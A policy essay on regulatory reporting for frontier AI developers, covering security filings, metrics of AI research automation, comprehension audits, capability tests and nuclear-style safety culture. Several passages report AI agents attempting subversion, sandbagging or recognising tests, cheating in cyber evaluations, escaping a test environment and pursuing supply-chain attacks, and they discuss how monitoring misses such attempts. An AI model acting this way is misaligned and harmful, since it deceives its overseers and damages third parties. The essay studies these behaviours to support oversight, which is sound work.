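Companies would need to file through a confidential channel, as is usually suggested, and the NRC already keeps its security indicators secret. But this may not be enough to protect the information, since the chemical plants and banks also used channels they believed were confidential.

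A stronger reply is to leave the details with the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to part of an audit team on the company's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Gomez and colleagues consider similar arrangements, including secure rooms and access that expires, and acknowledge that giving auditors more technical information improves audits but also increases the security risk.

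The form could then be short. It would give the date of the last attack test, the kind of attacker simulated and whether the company had fixed what the testers found, but not where the weights are. To stop a company from quietly rewriting the full report before an inspector arrives, officials could require it to file a cryptographic hash of the document, a short string of characters that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if a single word does.

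If the reports stay on company premises, nobody at the regulator can compare six of them side by side. To avoid repeating the failure at Davis-Besse, the same few people should visit all the developers, even though this makes each of those people a more valuable target for a spy.

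## What can a form show about AI used inside the company that built it?

The models thieves most want to steal are often ones that a company's staff already use but its customers cannot. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both in use inside their companies before public release. A law that applies only when a company releases a model does not cover that period.

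Much of this internal work is AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. AI has also started to help choose what to research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared its model Claude with human researchers on choosing the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

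In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry about an "oversight gap" between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because AI systems produce more work to check and companies may employ fewer people able to check it. It can also narrow the gap because AI agents leave detailed logs and companies can watch them continuously, which human staff would not tolerate.

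### What California collects

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The developer's published safety framework must also explain how the developer manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

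The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments themselves, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties. They exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

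The law does not list what a summary must contain. One company could send two pages concluding that the risk is low while another sends thirty pages of test results, and officials would struggle to compare them. They also can't tell from a summary what the company chose not to assess. The good-faith exemption makes this worse, because a company that sincerely reads "internal use" narrowly can leave a great deal out.

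ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticized the law before it took effect for having no systematic way to check compliance. ARI expected the state to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors were more favorable, treating the law as a first step that will generate evidence for later policy. More than a year after it passed, they still considered some basic choices unsettled, including how officials should sort incident reports. They also said California would need to respond to the prospect of AI that fully automates AI research. Because the summaries are confidential, the public has learned more in the first year about what models can do than about what companies tell the state.

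The state could easily improve the summaries by adding a standard first page that lists each unreleased model in use and the date staff began using it. The company could copy most of this page from its model inventory.

### Fourteen ways to measure automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They also rate each metric's feasibility, which is roughly how easily a company could collect it. The table groups the metrics by where the answer comes from.

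| Source | What the company measures | Feasibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Number of AI researchers, by team and seniority | Moderate to high | Hiring also depends on funding and the job market |
| Records | How computing is divided among activities | Moderate to high | Companies define the activities differently |
| Records | Computing as a share of research spending | High | Chip prices affect it too |
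| Records | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Judgement | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Staff may play it down |
| Judgement | Defects in AI's work, and when staff found them | Low to moderate | People disagree about what a defect is |
| Judgement | Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Some attempts go unnoticed |
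| Test | Scores on tests of AI research skills | High | Tests are tidier than real research |
| Test | AI alone compared with people, and with people using AI | Moderate | People's skills vary |
| Test | How often monitoring catches staged sabotage | Low to moderate | Staged attempts may be unrealistic |
| Test | Tendency to behave in ways the developer did not intend | High | Models may notice that they are being tested |
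| Test | Fall in the computing needed for a fixed test score | Moderate to high | AI may not be the cause |
| Survey | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | High | Estimates are subjective |
| Time tracking | How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Staff may object on privacy grounds |

A metric can have a high feasibility rating and still be unsuitable for a form. For example, any company can ask its staff how much faster AI makes them, but two people with the same job may give very different answers. The four metrics from company records come closest to working as form fields.

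Headcount is already in the personnel system, so a form would only need a rule for excluding staff who build products on top of finished models. Chan and colleagues also want to measure how widely researchers' performance varies, for example by salary or number of code changes. Companies would find that much harder to standardize. A steady headcount should not reassure officials, because people may become more valuable until AI can do nearly everything.

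Companies track their computing closely because it is expensive. The metric divides it among training, evaluation, experiments, staff use of AI and customer use of AI. If staff use grows much faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research. A form would need rules for borderline cases, such as an AI agent that runs experiments.

Computing's share of research spending is the easiest metric to calculate, but it is very easy to misread. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on computing for research, $1.5 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on everything else, so computing's share is 75%. It then uses AI to replace a third of its staff spending, which takes $0.5 billion of extra computing and raises the share to 81%. If the price of computing also falls by a third that year, the share is 74%. The form would show almost no change even though AI had replaced a third of the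 research payroll.

A permission list records what AI systems may do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and what human approval each action needs. It is the only one of the four that shows officials what AI could do before it acts. Chan and colleagues warn that managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them, so an inspector would have to compare the list with the logs.

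### Incidents that nobody noticed

The three metrics that need judgement cover what officials would most like to know. For high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, Chan and colleagues suggest that staff fill in a short survey each time. Staff would tick whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that managers adopted almost unchanged, then rate how crucial the AI was. Two managers could read the same AI-drafted memo and give different ratings, and neither has much reason to admit that the AI made the decision.

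To measure defects, a company would take a random sample of AI's work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record any defects and when staff found them. This works fairly well for code, but a flawed conclusion in a research paper may go unnoticed for years, and researchers may never agree that it was flawed. A fall in recorded defects could mean that AI's work has improved or that staff have stopped checking it carefully.

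Subversion, which includes sabotaging an experiment, hiding a way into the company's software or manipulating a test result, is the hardest to count. A model that deletes a file may be pursuing a goal of its own or may have misunderstood an instruction, and its stated reasoning can be misleading. So companies need to describe each case, including why they think it happened, and someone has to read the descriptions.

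The total also depends on how well the company monitors its AI agents. Suppose the agents attempt subversion 40 times in each of two years, and monitoring catches 25% of the attempts in the first year and 75% in the second. The company reports 10 incidents and then 30, so it appears three times as dangerous after improving its monitoring.

Chan and colleagues' metric for staged sabotage could partly correct for this. A company would instruct a model to attempt sabotage in a sealed-off copy of its research systems, then report how often its monitoring caught the attempts. If monitoring caught 25% of the staged attempts and 10 real ones, a reasonable guess would be 40 real attempts in total. That guess would be too low if models hide real attempts better than staged ones. A regulator should collect both the catch rate and the number of real attempts caught, and not rely on either alone.

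In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that outside testers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it now monitors more of its training and testing. A company with such gaps could still truthfully tick a box saying that it monitors its agents.

Chan and colleagues single out four of the 14 metrics for confidential reporting to governments: how computing is divided, computing's share of research spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and subversion incidents. The first two are accounting figures, and the other two have the paper's lowest feasibility rating. Permission lists should probably be reported too, because they are easy to file and most of the other metrics show automation only after it has happened.

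Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might report these metrics as industry-wide totals. This would protect commercial secrets, but officials could not see which company had a problem.

Even accurate figures would leave officials unsure when to act. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said what value of these metrics would show that automation has gone too far. They cite a 2026 survey of 25 AI researchers by Severin Field and colleagues. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but participants doubted that anyone could define a good limit. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real worry. A regulator could still use the numbers to decide when to ask questions.

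### Could a filing have warned officials about the summer's incidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents with unreleased models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic's account, dated 30 July, covered three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

A company may take "internal use" to mean staff using a model for their work, which does not obviously include evaluations. If the law doesn't say whether evaluations count, a developer could honestly leave the models it is testing out of its filing.

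A better field would cover every place where an unreleased model can take actions, including tests, and require the company to state whether the model can reach outside systems from there. If a company had reported that a model with strong hacking skills could reach the internet during tests, an official would have had good reason to call and ask what would stop it from attacking a real target, even though the field would not have predicted what any model did. Companies would have to update the field as soon as the answer changed, since a quarterly filing could arrive weeks after the tests had finished.

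### Why the companies' own percentages don't compare

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published figures on how much of their work AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. The first figure covers AI R&D work and the second covers code changes, so they don't show that Anthropic is about twice as automated as Google DeepMind.

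The two figures cover different work: Anthropic's covers research and development, while Google DeepMind's covers only code changes, where a corrected typo might count as much as a new training method. They also differ in how much human involvement they allow. Anthropic used a scale published by Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" (quoted in Bodkin and colleagues). A human who corrects an AI's course is also steering it, so the same work could count as led by AI at Anthropic and as needing a human at Google DeepMind.

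Suppose a third company made 1,000 code changes last month. AI agents completed 120 with nobody steering them. In another 180, an agent did most of the work but a person corrected it once or twice. Staff did more of the work on the remaining 700. The company could truthfully report both that 88% of its changes needed a human to steer or contribute and that AI led 30% of all changes.

Anthropic's figure is also weak because the company's own models did the rating. If a newer model rates the same work differently, the share could change even if who did what stays the same. A regulator could check for this by sending companies the same test cases, as with incident reports, and having any model that rates the work label them too.

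Companies can also give different accounts of how much AI speeds up their research. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI's help offset something else that was slowing the lab down. A form would have to specify what companies should compare their progress with, such as the previous year's progress or the progress they would have made without AI.

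In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). From August to October, the outside evaluator METR examined internal data, the scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times, a wide range even with access to the company.

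Researchers also disagree about how to interpret productivity figures. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the boost in staff productivity it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood guesses that overall progress would double once AI made researchers' labour about five times as fast. A finding that AI made staff four times as productive would therefore be alarming on Redwood's reasoning but reassuring on Anthropic's.

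AI can also lead a large share of tasks without being able to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. This result covers only one technique in an early version of the test, but it fits Chan and colleagues' warning that a single human task, such as choosing the research direction, can hold back progress after AI has taken over most of the others. Automating that last task could then speed up progress sharply while barely changing the figures on a form.

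### Testing whether staff understand the work

Under Epoch's definition, AI can lead a task while the human who approves the result does not understand it. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues argue that human approval means little in such cases and propose comprehension audits to check whether the people responsible for a piece of research can explain it.

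Auditors with extended access to a company would first pick a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They would choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sudden drop in human review. They would study the code and records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that no one had time to prepare.

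The meeting would resemble a doctoral thesis defense and last perhaps ninety minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They would have to explain the design, how the software behaves, what could make it fail and why they made the main decisions. At least one person would need to give an adequate answer on each important aspect. Nobody would have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already understands.

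The auditors would grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including internal use, until the team fixed the problem. The whole unit could lose its authority to release anything if failures were repeated. The team could appeal to a review board, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal. Individual staff would face no punishment, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

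The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If staff failed to understand 25% of contributions, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, it would take 90 audits. Random audits are therefore suited to detecting widespread failures of understanding, but auditors would need good warning signs to catch an isolated lapse.

Bodkin and colleagues compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026 in open-source AI projects, whose code and review comments are public. Their data cover 224 organizations and 54,000 to 162,000 completed code changes per quarter. Among regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others.

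But the share of changes that received some human review stayed at about 80% where there was no detectable AI use. The share was lower for AI-assisted changes, though that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor. A template field for "share of code changes reviewed by a person" would have shown little of the drop in comments.

The fall in comments is limited evidence of neglect. Contributors submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written about as many comments in total as before. Reviewers could have been overstretched, or the code could have needed fewer corrections. Comments also fell sharply on changes with no sign of AI use, perhaps because some contributors used AI without leaving a trace. Open-source projects may also differ from frontier developers, and none of these figures directly measures whether anybody understood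 the code.

No frontier developer has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' training. At that rate, six developers would need 12 full-time auditors who understand frontier research well enough to question the people doing it, and the developers want to hire people with that knowledge too. Auditors who rely on a company for income or continued access might also hesitate to fail it, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by someone the company did not choose.

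Some researchers want to automate AI research completely, with AI checking AI. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies should keep human oversight until someone makes a strong case that full automation is safe. A harder objection is that a team can understand its work perfectly and still build something dangerous. The audits would not catch this, because the rubric explicitly does not count errors of scientific judgement as failures.

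A company could report its audit results on a form if it listed random audits separately from those prompted by warning signs. Otherwise, a company whose auditors were good at spotting trouble would appear to have the worst staff. Different auditors would also have to apply the same grading standards. Bodkin and colleagues would require two auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90% of their ratings in the pilot. That bar is too low if nearly everyone passes, since two auditors who each passed 95% of cases at random would agree on 90.5% of ratings, even though their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

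## Can fixed tests track new and dangerous capabilities?

Staff can understand every line of their work and still not know what the finished model can do, so developers and governments run capability evaluations. These give a model tasks related to some danger, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how well it does. A fixed test seems well suited to a template because every model gets the same tasks, software marks the answers, and the company reports one score that officials can compare with a threshold.

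If a test has 50 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60%, a model that solves 24 is below it and one that solves 33 is above. Two competent people who run the same software with the same settings should get similar scores, so the measure is fairly reliable. It can still mislead officials if models become good enough to solve every task, if testers make too little effort to draw out a model's best performance (which evaluators call elicitation), if a model recognizes the test and behaves differently, or if nobody has written a test for the danger.

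### How long does a test last?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In AISI's tests, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and models could set off alarms without penalty.

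AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had models attack it with their cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

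Models improved while AISI was building the range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, assuming 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, test builders have to design tests for models that don't exist yet.

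Once two models succeed on every run of a test, their success rates can't show which is better. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%. The two newer models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Public tests have the same problem. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on one called ExploitBench.

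A test with several levels of difficulty stays useful for longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, compares two OpenAI models on the company's FrontierCyber tests. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so the tests can still measure progress in later models. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the people who sorted the tasks may have misjudged which ones are difficult for a model.

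### Measuring the length of a task

METR tries to avoid a ceiling by reporting how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on each task and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's "time horizon", and s is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so METR's usual figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

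Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and they estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon does not mean a model can reliably do 27 hours of work. If s were 0.8, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4.8 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about five minutes. Officials worried about an unsupervised model would care about high reliability, which is the hardest to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

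A regulator could not simply record the horizon each year and compare the figures. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. By early March, about five weeks later, the revised tasks were already close to the limit of what they could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

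METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than other experts, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a legal threshold set at a particular horizon might take effect about four months too early or too late. ErnestScribbler warns that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias he could not test.

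Kinniment and colleagues find that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Software can mark a coding task but not a choice of research direction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As models reach top scores on the tests that software can mark, the tests that still distinguish between them will increasingly need expert markers, who may disagree.

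### The score depends on how hard testers try

Testers usually run a model inside a harness, a program that lets it use tools, keeps notes for it and prompts it to try again after a failure. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk, which depends on the model together with its harness, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments and so benefits from alarm, but a ranking that changes with the harness is still a problem for fixed tests.

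Test results also depend on how much computing an agent may use. AISI found that raising that limit changes the agent's measured capability and even how fast frontier models appear to improve. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy. Under the 2.5 million limit in AISI's February estimate, a typical run would have stopped about 3% of the way through, and the company could have truthfully reported a failure.

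A developer that wants a low score can get one without lying, by using a plain harness, a small budget and one attempt per task. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries. Its score is 30% if the developer reports single attempts, but it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An attacker who can keep trying will care about the 97% figure.

Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes did not come from the skill the testers meant to measure. A person or another program has to read the record of what the model did before anyone can interpret the score.

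### What if the model knows it is a test?

An AI model may recognize a test without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognized an emissions test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In April 2026 AISI reported putting an open-source agent in a sealed-off environment on its research platform and trying to hide clues about where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators.

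Recognizing a test matters if it leads a model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly. In a game run by AISI, one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another used ten detection methods to try to tell them from ordinary models. The second team could not do so reliably. Further training on even one correct answer recovered the hidden skill, but it also improved some ordinary models, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging. Because people trained these models to underperform, the game doesn't show how often models would do so unprompted.

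When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it combined open-ended checking with a standard "assurance checklist" that OpenAI filled in. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but judged that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. An outsider would struggle to get these assurances by testing alone, because only the developer knows how it trained the model, but the checklist's value depends on the developer's honesty.

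### Dangers that nobody wrote a test for

A fixed test can cover a new danger once somebody has noticed it. A cyber range measures whether a model can break into the target. In 2026, during a routine evaluation, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. The success rate on the intended target would not have revealed such behaviour. In September AISI published a simulation that does measure it, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

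The Hugging Face incident in July was similar. Booz Allen describes a model that found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network, so the test created the danger.

Developers may also miss a dangerous capability because they were working on something else. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. The same may happen in biology. In October AISI published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild specialized biological AI tools from limited information. A company that tested its coding model only on biology questions would not learn whether the model could do this.

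### What can a company report about any test?

Companies that run different tests can still use a standard form to describe how they ran them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting standard called STREAM after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It initially covers tests for chemical and biological risks and comes with a three-page template. Developers explain what threat the test relates to, how they built and marked it, which version of the model they tested and how they tried to draw out its abilities. They also report the results with their uncertainty, the scores of human experts or other comparison groups, and how the results affected their conclusions.

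Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin give enough detail about Zero Energy to fill in a similar form.

| Field | Entry for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Model version | Pre-release, with cyber safeguards off; AISI tested it on 10–13 November 2026 |
| Start and goal | Network access but no company login; obtain the scrambled password of one administrator |
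| Defences | Automated protection on the machines, but nobody responding to attacks; one set of Windows protections off; software updates from before September 2026 |
| Attempts | 12, all successful |
| Time and cost | Median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 |
| Elicitation | The model had only the goal and no human help; a better harness or bigger budget might improve results |
| Known faults | A router error let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones |

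The last row is easy to leave off a form, but it matters a lot here because the model started from a better position than AISI intended.

The model version and the number of attempts also affect what officials should conclude. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI tested first. Without a version field, the two results would seem to contradict each other. But if the two versions were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%.

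A human baseline is expensive, so companies will be tempted to skip it. Without one, officials can't tell how a 40% score compares with that of a biology student or a chemist with a search engine. Companies should report on the form how many people took the test, their qualifications, how long they had and whether those who gave up were counted. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed human attempts raised METR's time horizons by 28 to 47%.

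Developers have a poor record of disclosure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes companies' adoption of model cards and system cards, which describe a model and its limits, as uneven. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before publishing its model card, and xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. The index covers much more than safety tests, and its questions changed between the two years, so it is only indirect evidence of how well companies report their tests. California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but it does not prescribe fields like those in the table.

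Even when a form is complete, someone must judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule this out. AISI now says its results support the rating for both Astra models. It is debatable whether Zero Energy counts as a hardened target, since it had strong defences but no staff responding to attacks. OpenAI's caution is sensible, but another company could apply the same definition to the same result and choose a lower rating.

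### Should the government keep its test secret?

The United States is trying a standard test that companies can't study in advance. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, calls for a classified cyber benchmark and a threshold for deciding whether a model is a "covered frontier model". According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, developers may give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although the government has the least control over them after release.

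Keeping test tasks secret makes the test harder to game. Public tasks may end up in a model's training data, and a developer may tune the model to do well on them, or to do badly on them to stay under a threshold. Publishing detailed attack tasks could also help hackers measure and improve their own tools. But if evaluators test a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record the tasks. To prevent this, the government would have to run the model on its own machines, and then it would have to protect the weights.

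Keeping a test secret does not stop models from reaching the top score, and it makes other faults harder to find. AISI disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, so outsiders can allow for it. ErnestScribbler could recheck METR's horizons because METR published enough of its data. Nobody outside the government can do either for a classified benchmark. Campus Technology points out that customers will not know which tests evaluators ran, what counted as passing or how one model compares with another.

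Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public, technically grounded framework. They asked whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal, and accepted that some of the answer might have to go in a classified annex. The same division would work for the test itself. The government could keep current tasks secret and publish the number of tasks, the budget per attempt, the human baseline and how many tasks the best model now solves. It could also publish old tasks once models solve them all, provided the tasks would not help attackers. Zero Energy's short life suggests that models would soon solve them.

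### What open-ended testers find

Expert evaluators can also work without a fixed list of tasks. They follow up odd behaviour, change their methods and read the record of what the model did. In the Zero Energy runs, AISI noticed that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. A count of successes would not have shown this behaviour. The outside testers who found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents also had to look for weaknesses that nobody had listed.

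Such results depend heavily on who does the testing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against attempts to trick AI models into misbehaving. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new team adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The study tested safeguards, not capabilities, but evaluators who stop too early will overestimate how well safeguards work and underestimate what models can do.

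Testers with access to confidential evidence cannot always publish it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

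A regulator can make such work easier to judge by requiring evaluators to record their hours, qualifications and access, and to keep the full record of each run so that another team can review it. It could also occasionally have two teams test the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 12 dangerous behaviours, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which would leave about four undiscovered, since the teams found 16 between them. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious problems first.

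## Can safety culture and the quality of decisions be measured?

Outside testers can report dangerous behaviours in a new model, but the developer's managers decide whether to delay the launch. Their decision depends partly on whether staff pass on bad news and whether anyone changes plans in response. Tests of the model do not cover these habits. Nuclear regulators have tried to assess them since the 1986 Chernobyl accident, after which the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" to the industry.

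### How the nuclear regulator looks for it

The NRC describes a positive safety culture as a "collective commitment by leaders and individuals" to put safety ahead of competing goals (quoted in Union of Concerned Scientists, *NRC Safety Culture*, 2017). Its 2011 policy statement urges plant owners to have such a culture but does not require it (Lochbaum, *NRC and Safety Culture*, 2014).

*Safety Culture Common Language* (Keefe, Frahm and colleagues, 2014) divides safety culture into ten traits. Leaders show by their actions that safety comes first, and staff take personal responsibility for it. People follow careful work processes, find and fix problems promptly, keep learning, communicate well about safety and respect one another. They can raise concerns without fear, they question what they see, and they make decisions systematically.

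Inspectors look for these traits partly through patterns in their ordinary findings. If a worker does maintenance without an approved work order, for example, the inspector records the lapse and can label it with the habit that contributed most, such as poor control of work. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes the rules of the time, under which four findings with the same label within 12 months made a theme. The NRC then opened a formal issue if it doubted that the operator was dealing with the cause. The labels are standard, but inspectors decide which one applies.

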